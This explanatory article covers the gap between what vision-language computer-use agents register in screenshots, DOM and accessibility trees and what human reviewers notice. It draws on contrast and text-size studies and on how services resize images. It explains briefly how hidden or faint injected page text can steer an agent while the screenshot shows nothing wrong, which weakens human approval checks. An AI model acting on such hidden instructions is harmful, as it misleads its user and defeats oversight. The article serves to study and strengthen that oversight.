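# What vision-language agents read in a screenshot that human reviewers miss

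## What the agent receives and what the reviewer sees

A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. It is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model works in a loop, receiving a picture of the screen, choosing an action, and receiving a new picture once the action has taken effect. People use these agents to fill in forms, test websites and work through tasks in ordinary applications. An agent can also buy the wrong thing or send the wrong file, so people check its work, often by looking at screenshots. A reviewer is a person who judges an agent's actions from what the screen showed, either live or afterwards.

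The perception gap is the difference between what the agent registers at a step and what a reviewer notices in that step's screenshot. Some of its causes are in human eyesight and others are in software, and a fix for one cause may not help with another. The easiest way to tell the causes apart is to follow a single step from end to end, first on the agent's side and then on the reviewer's.

### From page to action

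Suppose an agent has to book a train ticket on a website. The browser reads the page's HTML and builds a tree of its elements, the DOM (Document Object Model). It then works out where each element goes and paints the result as pixels. The part of the page that the window currently shows is the viewport. A program outside the model captures the viewport as a screenshot, a grid of pixels. Each pixel is three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue.

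The model controls the browser through an application. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for screen control by the company's Claude models, describes the process. The application sends the task to the model, receives a request for an action such as taking a screenshot or clicking at certain coordinates, carries it out on the machine, and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting another action. A run is the full sequence of observations and actions in one task.

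A screenshot often changes size before it reaches the model. Services limit how large an image their models accept, and either the customer's application or the service shrinks any image that exceeds the limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, downscales every screenshot before sending it. Anthropic gives the example of a 16-inch MacBook Pro, whose screenshots start at 3456×2234 pixels. The image the model receives, called the model input image, may therefore differ from the file on disk.

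Several of OpenAI's models then divide the image into patches of 32×32 pixels and turn the patches into tokens, the units in which a language model handles all its input. An image of 2048×2048 pixels would need 4,096 patches. At one detail setting for GPT-6 Astra, the service allows 2,500, so it first reduces the image to 1600×1600. Each patch holds 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The model may give some patches more weight than others, but it processes all of them, including those in the footer, whereas a human reviewer can miss a region by not looking at it.

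Finally, the model writes an action. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command like click(450,320) means nothing without the screenshot it refers to, so a reviewer who has only the list of actions cannot tell what the agent clicked, let alone why. Not every action has its own screenshot, either. In Anthropic's tool, the model can request a click, some typing and a screenshot in a single response. Only the screenshot request has to return an image; the click and the typing can return just the text "OK".

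### Inputs other than the picture

The agent described so far works from pixels alone, as many agents do. The benchmark *OS-Omni* (2026) uses screenshots as its main setting because every platform can supply them, and describes this as the recent trend. Other agents receive the page's structure along with the screenshot or instead of it.

The page structure commonly comes as the DOM, passed to the model as text, or as the accessibility tree, a simplified version that browsers produce for screen readers. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) defines the accessibility tree as a subset of the DOM that contains only the elements relevant to presenting the content. In an example from Vardanyan's *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of nested HTML in the DOM but only two entries in the accessibility tree, a heading and a text box.

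A page's HTML and accessibility tree don't exactly match what appears in a screenshot. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints one wiki home page in all three forms, and the HTML opens with a declaration of the character encoding, which visitors to the page don't see. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how websites can recognise agents, notes that input from the DOM can expose content that is hidden from people, off-screen or visually played down. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll to find a button below the viewport, while one that reads the page's structure may find it without scrolling.

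How much of this extra content reaches the agent depends on small settings. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model can request a page's accessibility tree, which covers only visible elements by default. Setting the filter to "all" adds elements outside the viewport. The test harness in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) removes elements that are off-screen, covered by others, or switched off in the page's styling. It does not filter by text colour, so text that matches its background would presumably remain.

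Agents with several inputs are common enough that a reviewer should expect them. At every step, the agents in *ANGLER* (2026) receive the instruction, the page's address, their previous action, the accessibility tree and a screenshot of the viewport. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for professional desktop software, adds the contents of the clipboard and the titles of all open windows. An agent using Anthropic's browser tool may not need a screenshot at all. In the documentation's opening example, the model opens a page, reads a text list of its links and buttons, and can then click a link by its reference number. The documentation also recommends reading the tree before taking a screenshot, partly because the tree often uses fewer tokens.

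A product's name is not enough to identify what kind of agent it is. Kang and colleagues class Claude's computer-use agent as vision-based, which is true of the screen-control tool but not the browser tool. *ComponentBench* (2026) runs the same tasks with a screenshot only, with a screenshot plus accessibility tree, with numbered labels drawn over the screenshot, and through a separate framework that supplies DOM text. Finding out what an agent could have read at a given step therefore requires checking the configuration of that run.

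### The reviewer's path

The image passes through several stages before the reviewer sees it. The application saves a screenshot or records a video, and a dashboard displays the file, often as a thumbnail. The monitor's brightness, the room's lighting and the viewing distance all affect what the reviewer can see. The reviewer then spends a few seconds on the image, or skips it.

Each stage loses some detail. If a dashboard shows a 1920×1080 screenshot at 480 pixels wide, only one pixel in sixteen remains, and a letter 12 pixels high shrinks to 3. Video compression discards fine, faint detail first, because viewers rarely miss it. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) notes that the screenshot preserves the image's digital content, while people see the interface through a physical display and the human visual system.

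Developers' documentation gives some idea of what reviewers do in practice. OpenAI offers a booking demo in which a person can watch the browser, take control, and approve the reservation before the agent submits it. For its sample application, OpenAI advises inspecting the actions, the screenshots and the final state after the run. Neither procedure includes checking the page text or accessibility tree that the agent may have received.

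### Four sources of the gap

For a reviewer to notice what prompted an action, several things have to be true. The prompting content must be in the pixels at all. The picture on the reviewer's monitor must match the one the model received, at least in the part that matters. The content must be strong and large enough for an eye to pick out, and the reviewer must actually look at it. Each condition can fail without the others, which gives four sources of the perception gap:

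- content in the pixels but too faint or too small for a person to detect or read;
- content that a person could read but does not look at, since attention is limited;
- content absent from the pixels but present in another input, such as the DOM;
- differences between the saved screenshot and the model input image.

Faint content and absent content are easy to confuse because they look the same on a monitor. White text on a white background is absent from the screenshot if the two colours match exactly. Browsers smooth the edges of letters by mixing the text colour with the background colour, but here both are white, so every pixel has the value it would have had without the text. Enhancing the saved file cannot recover such text, and an agent that works from pixels alone cannot read it, but an agent that receives the DOM can.

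Suppose the text is slightly off-white, with pixel values of 250 on a background of 255. Its contrast ratio is about 1.04:1, on a web-accessibility scale that runs from 1:1 for identical colours to 21:1 for black on white. The page may look blank to a reviewer, but the screenshot file still contains the letters, five levels darker than the background, and a program that stretches the contrast will display them. An agent receives them in the screenshot without needing access to the DOM, though whether a given model registers them has to be tested.

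A report that an agent followed "invisible white text" does not establish how the agent read it. If the agent received only pixels, the text and background colours must have differed, and a reviewer can search the screenshot for that difference. If it also received the DOM, the screenshot may contain no trace of the text, and the reviewer would then need a record of the page text to explain the action.

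| Content | Agent with pixels only | Agent that also has the DOM | Reviewer of the screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in exactly the background colour | Cannot read it | Can read it | Has nothing to notice |
| Text a shade off the background | May read it | Can read it | May see a blank area |
| A paragraph below the viewport | Cannot read it before scrolling | Can read it, unless a filter removes it | Has nothing to notice |
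| A plain sentence in the footer | Can read it | Can read it | Can read it, if they look |
| Digits that only the site's own font displays correctly | Can read them | Finds unrelated characters in the DOM text | Can read them |

The last row comes from *WebFovea* (Han, 2026), which describes an agent built for a competition on live websites. Some sites store rarely used characters in the DOM that only the site's font draws as digits, so the screenshot contains information that the DOM lacks. Adding the DOM to a reviewer's record is useful, but the reviewer still needs the screenshot.

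### Why "the same screenshot" is often a false description

The images that the agent and the reviewer see often have only their source in common. People who describe this kind of oversight tend to say that both look at the same screenshot, but that is only sometimes true.

Even an agent's developer can miss this difference, as Han's competition agent shows. The agent captured its screen at 1920×1080 pixels, but none of its 1,312 clicks in the first full run landed to the right of pixel 1440 or below pixel 810. Han sent the model, Claude Opus 4.6, a test image with six markers at known positions and found that the service was shrinking each screenshot to about 1440×810 before the model received it. The model's coordinates were accurate for the smaller image, but the agent had applied them to the larger one. A reviewer with the saved files would have seen a sharper picture than the model received.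 Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that the service silently downscales 1920×1080 screenshots for the 4.6 models.

The model can also read text that the reviewer can't. Anthropic's screen-control tool includes a zoom function, which captures a chosen region at full resolution so that the model can read small text. If the log keeps only the full-screen images, that text is illegible in the reviewer's copy. Some agents also draw numbered labels over everything clickable before the model receives the image. Vardanyan found that on a crowded page these labels overlap until the model can't read the screenshot. If the log saves the screenshot without the labels, the reviewer can't see this problem.

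The model's input usually includes earlier screenshots as well. Han's agent kept the five most recent, along with the text of all its previous thoughts and actions. An agent may therefore click because of something in a screenshot from several steps earlier, which a reviewer of the current step does not have open.

A reviewer watching the screen live can still see things the agent does not. Claude Code hides other applications while it works, but it leaves the user's terminal window on the display and cuts it out of the screenshots. Han describes dropdown menus whose options the browser draws outside the page, so they never appear in the agent's screenshot. In one task, the model clicked the same menu nine times and gave up.

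### What approval takes for granted

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on human approval as a safeguard. Anthropic advises asking a person to confirm decisions with meaningful real-world consequences, and OpenAI lists purchases, data transmission and destructive changes as actions to confirm. A person who approves an action accepts its effect and usually also judges that it makes sense given what is on the screen. The perception gap undermines that judgement, but the person can still mostly judge the effect.

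In the train ticket example, if text that the reviewer cannot see leads the agent to add travel insurance, the insurance still appears at checkout, and an attentive reviewer can refuse it. But suppose the text states that the 9:10 train is cancelled, and the agent books the 9:40. The reviewer sees two trains and a reasonable choice of one. Nothing on the screen is wrong, and approving the booking does not confirm that the cancellation was real. Approval is a decent check on visibly bad actions but a poor one on actions that are bad only because of what prompted them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that the design of an agent's observations determines what it can know and verify, and this applies to the reviewer as well.

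A smaller weakness is that the screen can change between the screenshot and the click. OpenAI's sample code checks the button's position a second time in case the page has changed since approval. When a model requests several actions at once, Anthropic recommends asking for confirmation before each one, because a single response can complete a multistep operation.

Developers worry most about prompt injection, in which someone deliberately places text in the material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction, although it does not come from the user. The text may be in plain view on a page, or where the agent will pick it up but a person will not.

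Most hidden content, however, is unrelated to attacks. Pages contain labels for screen readers, closed menus, and chart values that appear only when the mouse pointer is over them. Vardanyan mentions sites that put tooltips and help texts at the very end of the page's code, far from the fields they explain, to get around a problem with overlapping layers. Pale grey text is often just a designer's preference. A monitor that flagged every page whose DOM contained words missing from the screenshot would flag any page long enough to scroll.

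## How faint text can be before people or models lose it

Human eyesight determines how faint text must be before a reviewer mistakes it for blank space, and scientists have measured eyesight since the nineteenth century. Whether the agent reads the text depends on the model, and measurements of models are recent and don't agree well with one another.

### Contrast and the threshold for seeing it

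Contrast is the size of a difference in luminance (the amount of light a surface sends towards the eye) relative to the overall level. For striped patterns, vision scientists usually use Michelson contrast:

contrast = (Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin)

Lmax and Lmin are the luminances of the lightest and darkest parts. The result is 0 for a uniform field and 1, or 100%, when the dark stripes give off no light.

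No single contrast divides the patterns a person sees from the ones they miss. Near the limit, the same observer sees a pattern on some trials and misses it on others. Experimenters therefore show it many times at each contrast, record how often the observer reports it, and fit a curve to the results. This curve is the psychometric function, and a common choice for it is the Weibull function:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

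P(c) is the probability of detecting the pattern at contrast c, α sets where on the contrast scale the curve rises, and β sets how steeply. If the best fit has α = 2% and β = 3, the observer detects the pattern on 12% of trials at 1% contrast, 63% at 2%, and 97% at 3%.

The threshold is the contrast at which P(c) reaches some agreed level, often 50%. Solving P(c) = 0.5 gives c = α(ln 2)^(1/β), which here is about 1.8%. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, so this observer's sensitivity is about 56.

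Sensitivity also depends on how fine the pattern is. Fineness is usually measured in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the visual field, which is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. People see faint patterns best when they are neither very gradual nor very fine. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, put the peak at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree. Estimates vary with the brightness and type of pattern. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, give 2 to 4, and *Beauty and the beholder*, a study of visual preference, gives an average near 4, with individuals ranging from 2 to 6.

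On a monitor with 60 pixels per degree, a pattern at 4 cycles per degree has stripes 7.5 pixels wide. The strokes of ordinary body text are often only one or two pixels wide, so much of the detail in small letters is at higher frequencies, where human sensitivity to contrast is already dropping.

People are very sensitive to contrast at their peak. In *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss*, a study of an inherited eye disease, 15 observers with normal sight had an average peak sensitivity of about 155, which means a contrast threshold of 0.65%. *Measuring contrast sensitivity* (Pelli and Bex, 2013) cites an 1860 review in which Gustav Fechner reported a threshold of 1% for a wide range of targets.

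An ordinary screenshot can barely represent a difference that small. A pixel value one level below white gives a Michelson contrast of about 0.45%. Two levels give about 0.9%, which is above the average threshold of those 15 observers if the pattern is close to the fineness the eye detects best.

### Grey 247 on white

Web designers use a different measure. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*, guidance from the body that publishes web standards, defines the contrast ratio as:

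contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 is that of the darker one, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The 0.05 stands for stray light, such as room light reflecting off the screen.

Relative luminance is not proportional to the pixel value. For a grey with pixel value v, the formula in W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* reduces to ((v/255 + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4, except for the very darkest greys. For letters of grey 247 on a white page, the calculation runs:

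- 247/255 = 0.969
- ((0.969 + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4 = 0.930, the relative luminance of the letters
- (1 + 0.05)/(0.930 + 0.05) = 1.07, the contrast ratio
- (1 − 0.930)/(1 + 0.930) = 0.036, the Michelson contrast

The text has a contrast ratio of 1.07:1, below the accessibility minimum of 4.5:1 for ordinary text. The lightest grey that meets this minimum on a white background has a value of 118 out of 255.

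Text this far below the minimum can still be visible, because the minimum is set for comfortable reading, with a margin for weaker eyes. Older display standards recommend a contrast ratio of at least 3:1 for people with normal vision. W3C multiplies that by 1.5 because visual acuity of 20/40, typical at around age 80, is associated with a loss of contrast sensitivity of about that factor. The text's Michelson contrast of 3.6% is still more than five times the 0.65% threshold.

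The two measures give very different results on dark pages. Letters of grey 8 on pure black have a contrast ratio of only 1.05:1, but their Michelson contrast is 100% because it treats black as emitting no light. The contrast ratio includes an allowance for stray light, and adding the same allowance to the Michelson calculation lowers the result to about 2.4%. The allowance makes almost no difference on a white page, so either measure works there, but the contrast ratio is the better guide for dark pages.

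Thin strokes can come out fainter than their specified colour because browsers smooth the edges of letters. A stroke of grey 247 that covers only half a pixel, for example, comes out near 251. W3C tells designers to check the colours specified in the page's code, since smoothing differs between users' machines. Someone reviewing a screenshot needs to check the pixels in the image instead, because they may be fainter than the code suggests.

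### Detecting, reading and noticing

A person detects text if they can tell that something is there, and the text is legible to them if they can identify the words. They notice it only if it catches their attention when they have no particular reason to look for it.

People can see letters, like stripes, at low contrast, at least when the letters are large. *Feasibility of a Web-Based Survey of Hallucinations and Assessment of Visual Function*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease, used an on-screen test with letters half a degree in size, about 5 millimetres at the usual viewing distance. Someone with normal vision would be able to name them down to a contrast of about 1.1%. The standard printed chart uses much larger letters, 4.8 centimetres high and viewed from a metre away according to *Measuring the Contrast Sensitivity Function in Non-Neovascular and Neovascular Age-Related Macular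 Degeneration*, so its thresholds don't apply to small text on a web page.

Fluent reading needs more contrast than this. *The impact of amblyopia, reduced viewing conditions and binocular vision*, a review of reading research, reports that people with normal vision cope well as contrast falls from 100% to about 10%. Below that, reading speed drops quickly, and text at 5% may be much harder to read.

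Grey 247 on white falls in this difficult range. Its Michelson contrast is 3.6%, or 7% by the measure letter charts usually use, which divides the drop in luminance by the luminance of the background. On a good monitor, a person with normal sight who looked straight at a line of this text at a reasonable size could probably read it with some effort.

Threshold experiments are a poor guide to whether a reviewer would notice faint text. In the laboratory, observers know that a pattern may appear and where, and they have to answer a question about it on every trial. A reviewer has a whole page to look at and is probably checking that the agent clicked the right button. Some cheap monitors also can't display the faintest differences. The Parkinson's study puts the smallest step on a 6-bit screen at about 1.2% contrast.

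A lot of the text that people call invisible is therefore detectable under good conditions but goes unnoticed. A hint about where to look may be enough for a reviewer to find text that is above the detection threshold on their monitor. Looking harder will not reveal text below that threshold, so the reviewer needs software that enhances the image.

Low contrast is also not a sign of bad intent. W3C's contrast minimum exempts disabled buttons, logos and pure decoration, and many ordinary pages have all three.

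### Contrast sensitivity in models

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested vision-language models in much the same way as human observers are tested. They filtered random noise to keep only detail near one spatial frequency, then varied its contrast. Each image measured 256×256 pixels and represented a patch of the visual field 4 degrees across. The frequencies went up to 32 cycles per degree, and each was shown at 160 contrast levels from 0 to 80%.

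For each image, the model answered yes or no to a question such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" Of the 25 wordings the team used, ten replaced "pattern" with another noun such as "structure", "design" or "noise", ten added a word such as "visible" or "discernible", and five changed the word order. With ten noise images for each combination, each model answered 40,000 questions at every frequency. The team then fitted the Weibull function to the share of yes answers, took the 50% point as the threshold, and averaged the sensitivity curves over the 25 wordings.

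Eight open models were compared with a standard human curve using correlation and root mean square error. Correlation measures whether a model's curve has the same shape as the human one. Root mean square error also depends on the curve's height, so a curve with the right shape but the wrong height has a high correlation and a large error.

| Model | Correlation with the human curve | Error in sensitivity |
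|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5 (8B) | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma (8B) | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5 (4B) | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3 (2B) | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 0.31 | 130.6 |

No model matched people on both measures, and the two with the most human-like shapes had the largest errors. Most models were off by 125 or more, which is large given that human sensitivity peaked at about 155 in the 15 observers mentioned earlier. The models were mainly too insensitive at low frequencies, where people do best. Some were more sensitive than people at high frequencies, which may matter for text because thin strokes are high-frequency detail. The larger model in a family was sometimes closer to the human shape and sometimes further from it.

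The InternVL2.5 models also often switched between yes and no when only the wording of the question changed, while LLaVA-1.5 was steadier. This is partly a known weakness of yes-or-no experiments, in which a person who says yes at the slightest hint gets a lower threshold than a cautious person with the same eyesight. Similarly, a model may be more likely to answer yes when asked whether an image contains "a noise" than when asked whether it contains "a motif". The fitted function makes this worse because it sets the probability of a yes to exactly zero at zero contrast, so it can't represent a model that answers yes to blank images.

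But the curves measure more than verbal habit. The team tested two InternVL3 models by adding noise to photographs in one frequency band at a time, keeping the total distortion constant, and asking the models to classify them. Accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies where the model's sensitivity peaked. Removing detail at those frequencies had a similar but smaller effect.

Cai and colleagues avoided the problem of wording by asking no questions. They tested 45 vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the rest of a model to use. For the detection tests, they gave each encoder a faint pattern and a uniform field, then measured the angle between the two resulting sets of numbers. An angle of zero means the encoder did not distinguish the images. For the human comparison, they used *castleCSF*, a model by Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) that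 combines measurements from 18 studies.

None of the encoders had the same limits as the eye, which would have made the angle about the same for every pattern at the human threshold. DINOv2, from Meta, at least showed a hump, while OpenCLIP and SAM-2 responded erratically from one frequency to the next. Some encoders showed no difference for most patterns near the human threshold.

The encoders matched human data much better on masking, in which a strong pattern makes a weaker one on top of it harder to see. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP came close to the human results. Cai and colleagues suggest that masking is common in photographs but barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds are rare, so the encoders had little chance to learn about such patterns. Most web pages have plain backgrounds, so an encoder trained on large numbers of screenshots might give different results.

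The method of questioning affects measurements of a model's contrast sensitivity too, so a figure means little without a description of how the researchers obtained it. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also tested CLIP and SigLIP2, which score how well a caption fits an image, by offering them captions such as "an image with a pattern" and "a flat image". The resulting curves were much flatter and higher than those of the conversational models. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was erratic in the tests by Cai and colleagues.

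### From noise patterns to words

These measurements don't show whether an agent will read a faint word. Filtered noise is random and contains nothing to recognise. Letters have familiar shapes and form words and sentences, so a reader who picks up half of them can often guess the rest. Their sharp edges also spread over many spatial frequencies, so a model that is weak in one band may detect them in another. Reading is also a different task from answering whether there is "a pattern", and one that vision-language models have been trained on at a huge scale.

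All of this suggests that models may read text fainter than their noise thresholds imply, and a study of agents that operate phones provides some direct evidence. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that six models read overlay text fainter than people usually notice in at least 18 of every 20 trials. But they tested no people and only cited a human threshold from a 1968 study of striped patterns. The study is therefore good evidence of what models can read but weak evidence of a gap between models and people, since a threshold for stripes doesn't establish what people can read or would notice on a phone.

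The missing experiment is simple. Researchers would place ordinary words at a range of contrasts in ordinary screenshots, give the same files to people and models, and ask both to write down everything they can read. A second group of people would review the same screenshots without knowing there was anything to find. Comparing the first group with the models would measure the difference in legibility, and comparing the two groups of people would measure how much readable text goes unnoticed.

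### Visible styling that sways an agent

An agent can also respond to visual details that a reviewer sees but doesn't consider significant. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR and changed the styling of one item on each, usually without changing its content. Their 48 variants covered background colour, text colour, font, size, position, sharpness and order. They had four agents browse the pages by scrolling and clicking, with 50 trials per variant, and counted how often each agent chose the altered item.

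Giving an item a coloured background raised its click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average. Enlarging the item also raised the rate, and moving it down the page lowered it. On Booking, the agent UI-TARS chose one hotel in 18% of trials when the hotel was first in the list and in none when it was in the middle. Blurring an item's picture usually made little difference, but blurring the whole item, including its text, greatly reduced its clicks.

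The averages don't show how oddly GLM-4.1V responded to background colour. It clicked its target in 28% of trials on the original pages, in 77% when the background was a certain green, and in 6% when it was a certain purple. A reviewer would see the purple box in the screenshot but have no reason to suspect that it had made the agent less likely to click.

Font and text colour had little consistent effect, but the study included no pale text. The five text colours it tested (purple, near-black, green, red and blue) all have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 on white by W3C's formula. The result therefore shows only that colour makes little difference to agents when they can read the text easily.

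Yu and colleagues point out that people, like agents, are drawn to bright colours, large items and the top of the page. But a reviewer checking why an agent chose a hotel will usually look at the price and ratings.

### Text that people read and models miss

Several studies found text that almost everyone can read but models can't. This is the opposite of most of the results described so far, in which models seemed better than human reviewers at seeing text.

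For *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 images from a content-moderation system, most of them profile photos. Each image's large-scale pattern of light and dark forms words that a person can read directly or by squinting. Six people transcribed all the images and scored 98.6 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit for nearly correct text. Qwen3-VL scored 24.4, Claude Opus 5 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2, and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. The team deliberately chose images with this kind of text, so the scores don't show how common it is.

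In tests on Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, removing fine detail helped much more than adjusting the contrast, so faintness was not the main problem. With the amount of visual input held constant at a low level, blurring the picture raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0. Fine texture seems to obscure the larger shapes.

Inside the model, too, hidden text was easier to detect than to read. The team trained simple classifiers on the output of the model's vision encoder, using synthetic images, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored 0.96 to 0.98 at detecting whether an image contained hidden text, but at most 0.72 at identifying Chinese characters. Much of the information was in the encoder's output, and further training taught the model to use it, raising its score on the moderation images from 26.5 to 88.6. This weakness was present in models that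 people were using in 2026, though it may not last.

İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested a different kind of image. Each of their 300 pictures contains two phrases in the same place, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people and six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic transcribed them at two sizes. The table gives the share of phrases they read exactly right.

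| | Ten people | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Outlined phrase, 512×512 pixels | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| Shaded phrase, 512×512 pixels | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| Outlined phrase, 64×64 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| Shaded phrase, 64×64 pixels | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

At the larger size, people read both phrases and the models read only the outlined one. Telling the models that there were two phrases, and how to look for the second, hardly helped. Some of them gave a second phrase, but it was usually unrelated to the one in the picture. At the smaller size the outlines disappeared, and the same models read the shaded phrase about as well as people did. So the models could recognise the shaded letters, but not when the outlined ones were on top.

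Shrinking a screenshot removes detail, but it can also bring out text that the model would have missed in a larger image. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the model reads more in the sharper of two copies. Shrinking doesn't reliably help, though. On the moderation images, reducing the picture to 40×40 pixels raised Qwen3-VL's score from 24.4 to 66.9 but halved Claude Opus 5's.

Older models had a similar weakness with cut-up or overlapping text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*Visible Yet Unreadable*, 2025) showed people and models 100 Chinese idioms with parts of neighbouring characters fused together, and 100 English words with one half printed over the other. People read all of them, but no model got more than about 5% of the idioms exactly right or more than 20% of the English words.

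Models and people miss different text. An agent may read a pale line that its reviewer overlooks, yet miss a word that the reviewer can read easily. İncidelen and colleagues mention watermarks and stamps as everyday examples of one text on top of another. If an agent misses a large, faint "VOID" stamped across an invoice and pays it, a reviewer who sees the stamp may assume that the agent saw it too and had a reason to pay.

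## How small text can be before people or models lose it

Even black text on a white page can go unread if it is small enough. A person's ability to read it depends on how large the letters appear to the eye, and a model's depends on how many pixels they cover in its input image. The reviewer's dashboard and the service that runs the model may shrink the same screenshot by different amounts, so either the reviewer or the model may have more trouble reading small text than the other.

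### Visual angle and the limits of the eye

Vision scientists measure text by its visual angle, the angle that a letter spans at the eye. Legge and Bigelow (2011), in *Does print size matter for reading?*, give the conversion:

angle in degrees = 57.3 × height / viewing distance

Height and distance have to be in the same unit, and a degree contains 60 arcminutes. A newspaper "x" 1.4 millimetres tall, read from 40 centimetres away, spans 0.2 degrees, or 12 arcminutes.

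Letters on the 20/20 line of an eye chart, the conventional standard for normal vision, are 5 arcminutes tall. People with normal vision can name them given unlimited time, but need larger print to read fluently. Legge and Bigelow put the smallest size at which people read at full speed at about 12 arcminutes, with estimates running from 9 to 18. Below that size, reading speed drops sharply. One explanation is that people recognise fewer letters at each glance and so need more glances. As contrast falls, reading slows sooner for very small print than for medium-sized print.

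The 12-arcminute figure is the height of a lowercase "x", about two-thirds the height of a capital, so capitals need to span about 18 arcminutes for full-speed reading. Some scripts need to be larger than English. In *Visual requirement for Chinese reading with normal vision*, 30 readers needed 7.1 arcminutes to identify Chinese characters and 24.2 to read them at full speed.

Converting angles to pixels requires assuming a display. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used 64 pixels per degree as typical of modern screens. At that density, a 20/20 letter is 5.3 pixels tall, and capitals must be about 19 pixels tall to be read at full speed. A 12-pixel capital spans 11 arcminutes, which is legible but a little slow to read. A viewer 60 centimetres from a monitor that is 60 centimetres wide and 2560 pixels across sees only about 45 pixels per degree, so the same letter spans 16 arcminutes.

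### How services resize a screenshot

In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out the rules four services apply to large images and checked those rules against the token counts the services reported.

Claude handles images in patches of 28×28 pixels. Anthropic's guide to image input, *Vision*, lists limits of 4,784 patches and 2576 pixels on the long side for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 of each for older models. A 2560×1440 screenshot needs 92×52 patches, or exactly 4,784, so it fits the newer limits at full size. For older models it shrinks to 1456×819, close to the size Han measured.

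Anthropic's service rejects oversized screenshots that an application returns through the computer-use or browser-use tools, so the application has to shrink them first. By default, the service shrinks other oversized images without warning. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* describes an option that makes the service return an error instead.

OpenAI's default setting keeps an image at full size but rejects it if it needs more than 30,000 patches of 32×32 pixels. A 6000×6000 image, the example in OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, needs 35,344. The "high" setting shrinks images to at most 2,500 patches. The host of Qwen, an open model, shrinks only images that need more than 16,384 patches of the same size.

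Gemini caps an image at 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens, depending on the setting, and the default is 1,120. Google does not publish how many pixels a token covers. Vohra and Xu estimated that the default keeps about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels on the long side, based on the text that Gemini 3.8 Flash could read.

Applied to a 3840×2160 screenshot, these rules give the following sizes:

| Service and setting | Image the model receives | Height of a 12-pixel capital |
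|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576×1449 | 8.1 pixels |
| Older Claude models | 1456×819 | 4.6 pixels |
| Gemini, default | about 2,300–2,600 pixels wide | about 7–8 pixels |
| Gemini, low | about 1,300 pixels wide | about 4 pixels |
| OpenAI, default | 3840×2160 | 12 pixels |
| OpenAI, high | about 2105×1184 | 6.6 pixels |
| Qwen, host's default | 3840×2160 | 12 pixels |

### An eye exam for models

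Vohra and Xu gave seven models a version of an optometrist's test to find out how many pixels the models need to read text. Each image showed a random five-character code in black on a small white label. The rest of the canvas was plain grey, apart from a thick red ring that made the label easy to find. The codes used 22 letters and digits, leaving out look-alikes such as O and 0.

The codes came in ten sizes, with capital letters from 4 to 128 pixels tall (the cap height), on four canvases from 1024×768 to 8000×6000. Each combination of size and canvas had 20 codes, so a model saw 800 images at each setting. An answer counted as correct only if all five characters were right. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers and defined the readable size as the cap height where the curve crossed 50%. If a model's errors on the five characters are independent, reading 50%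 of codes correctly corresponds to reading about 87% of characters correctly.

The table gives the readable cap height for each canvas width, in pixels of the original image. For the older Claude limit, the team shrank the images itself.

| Model and setting | 1024 | 2048 | 4096 | 8000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, current limit | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, older limit | 4.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
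| Claude Sonnet 5.5, current limit | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older limit | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high (same as default) | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ultra high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 4.3 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 19.7 |
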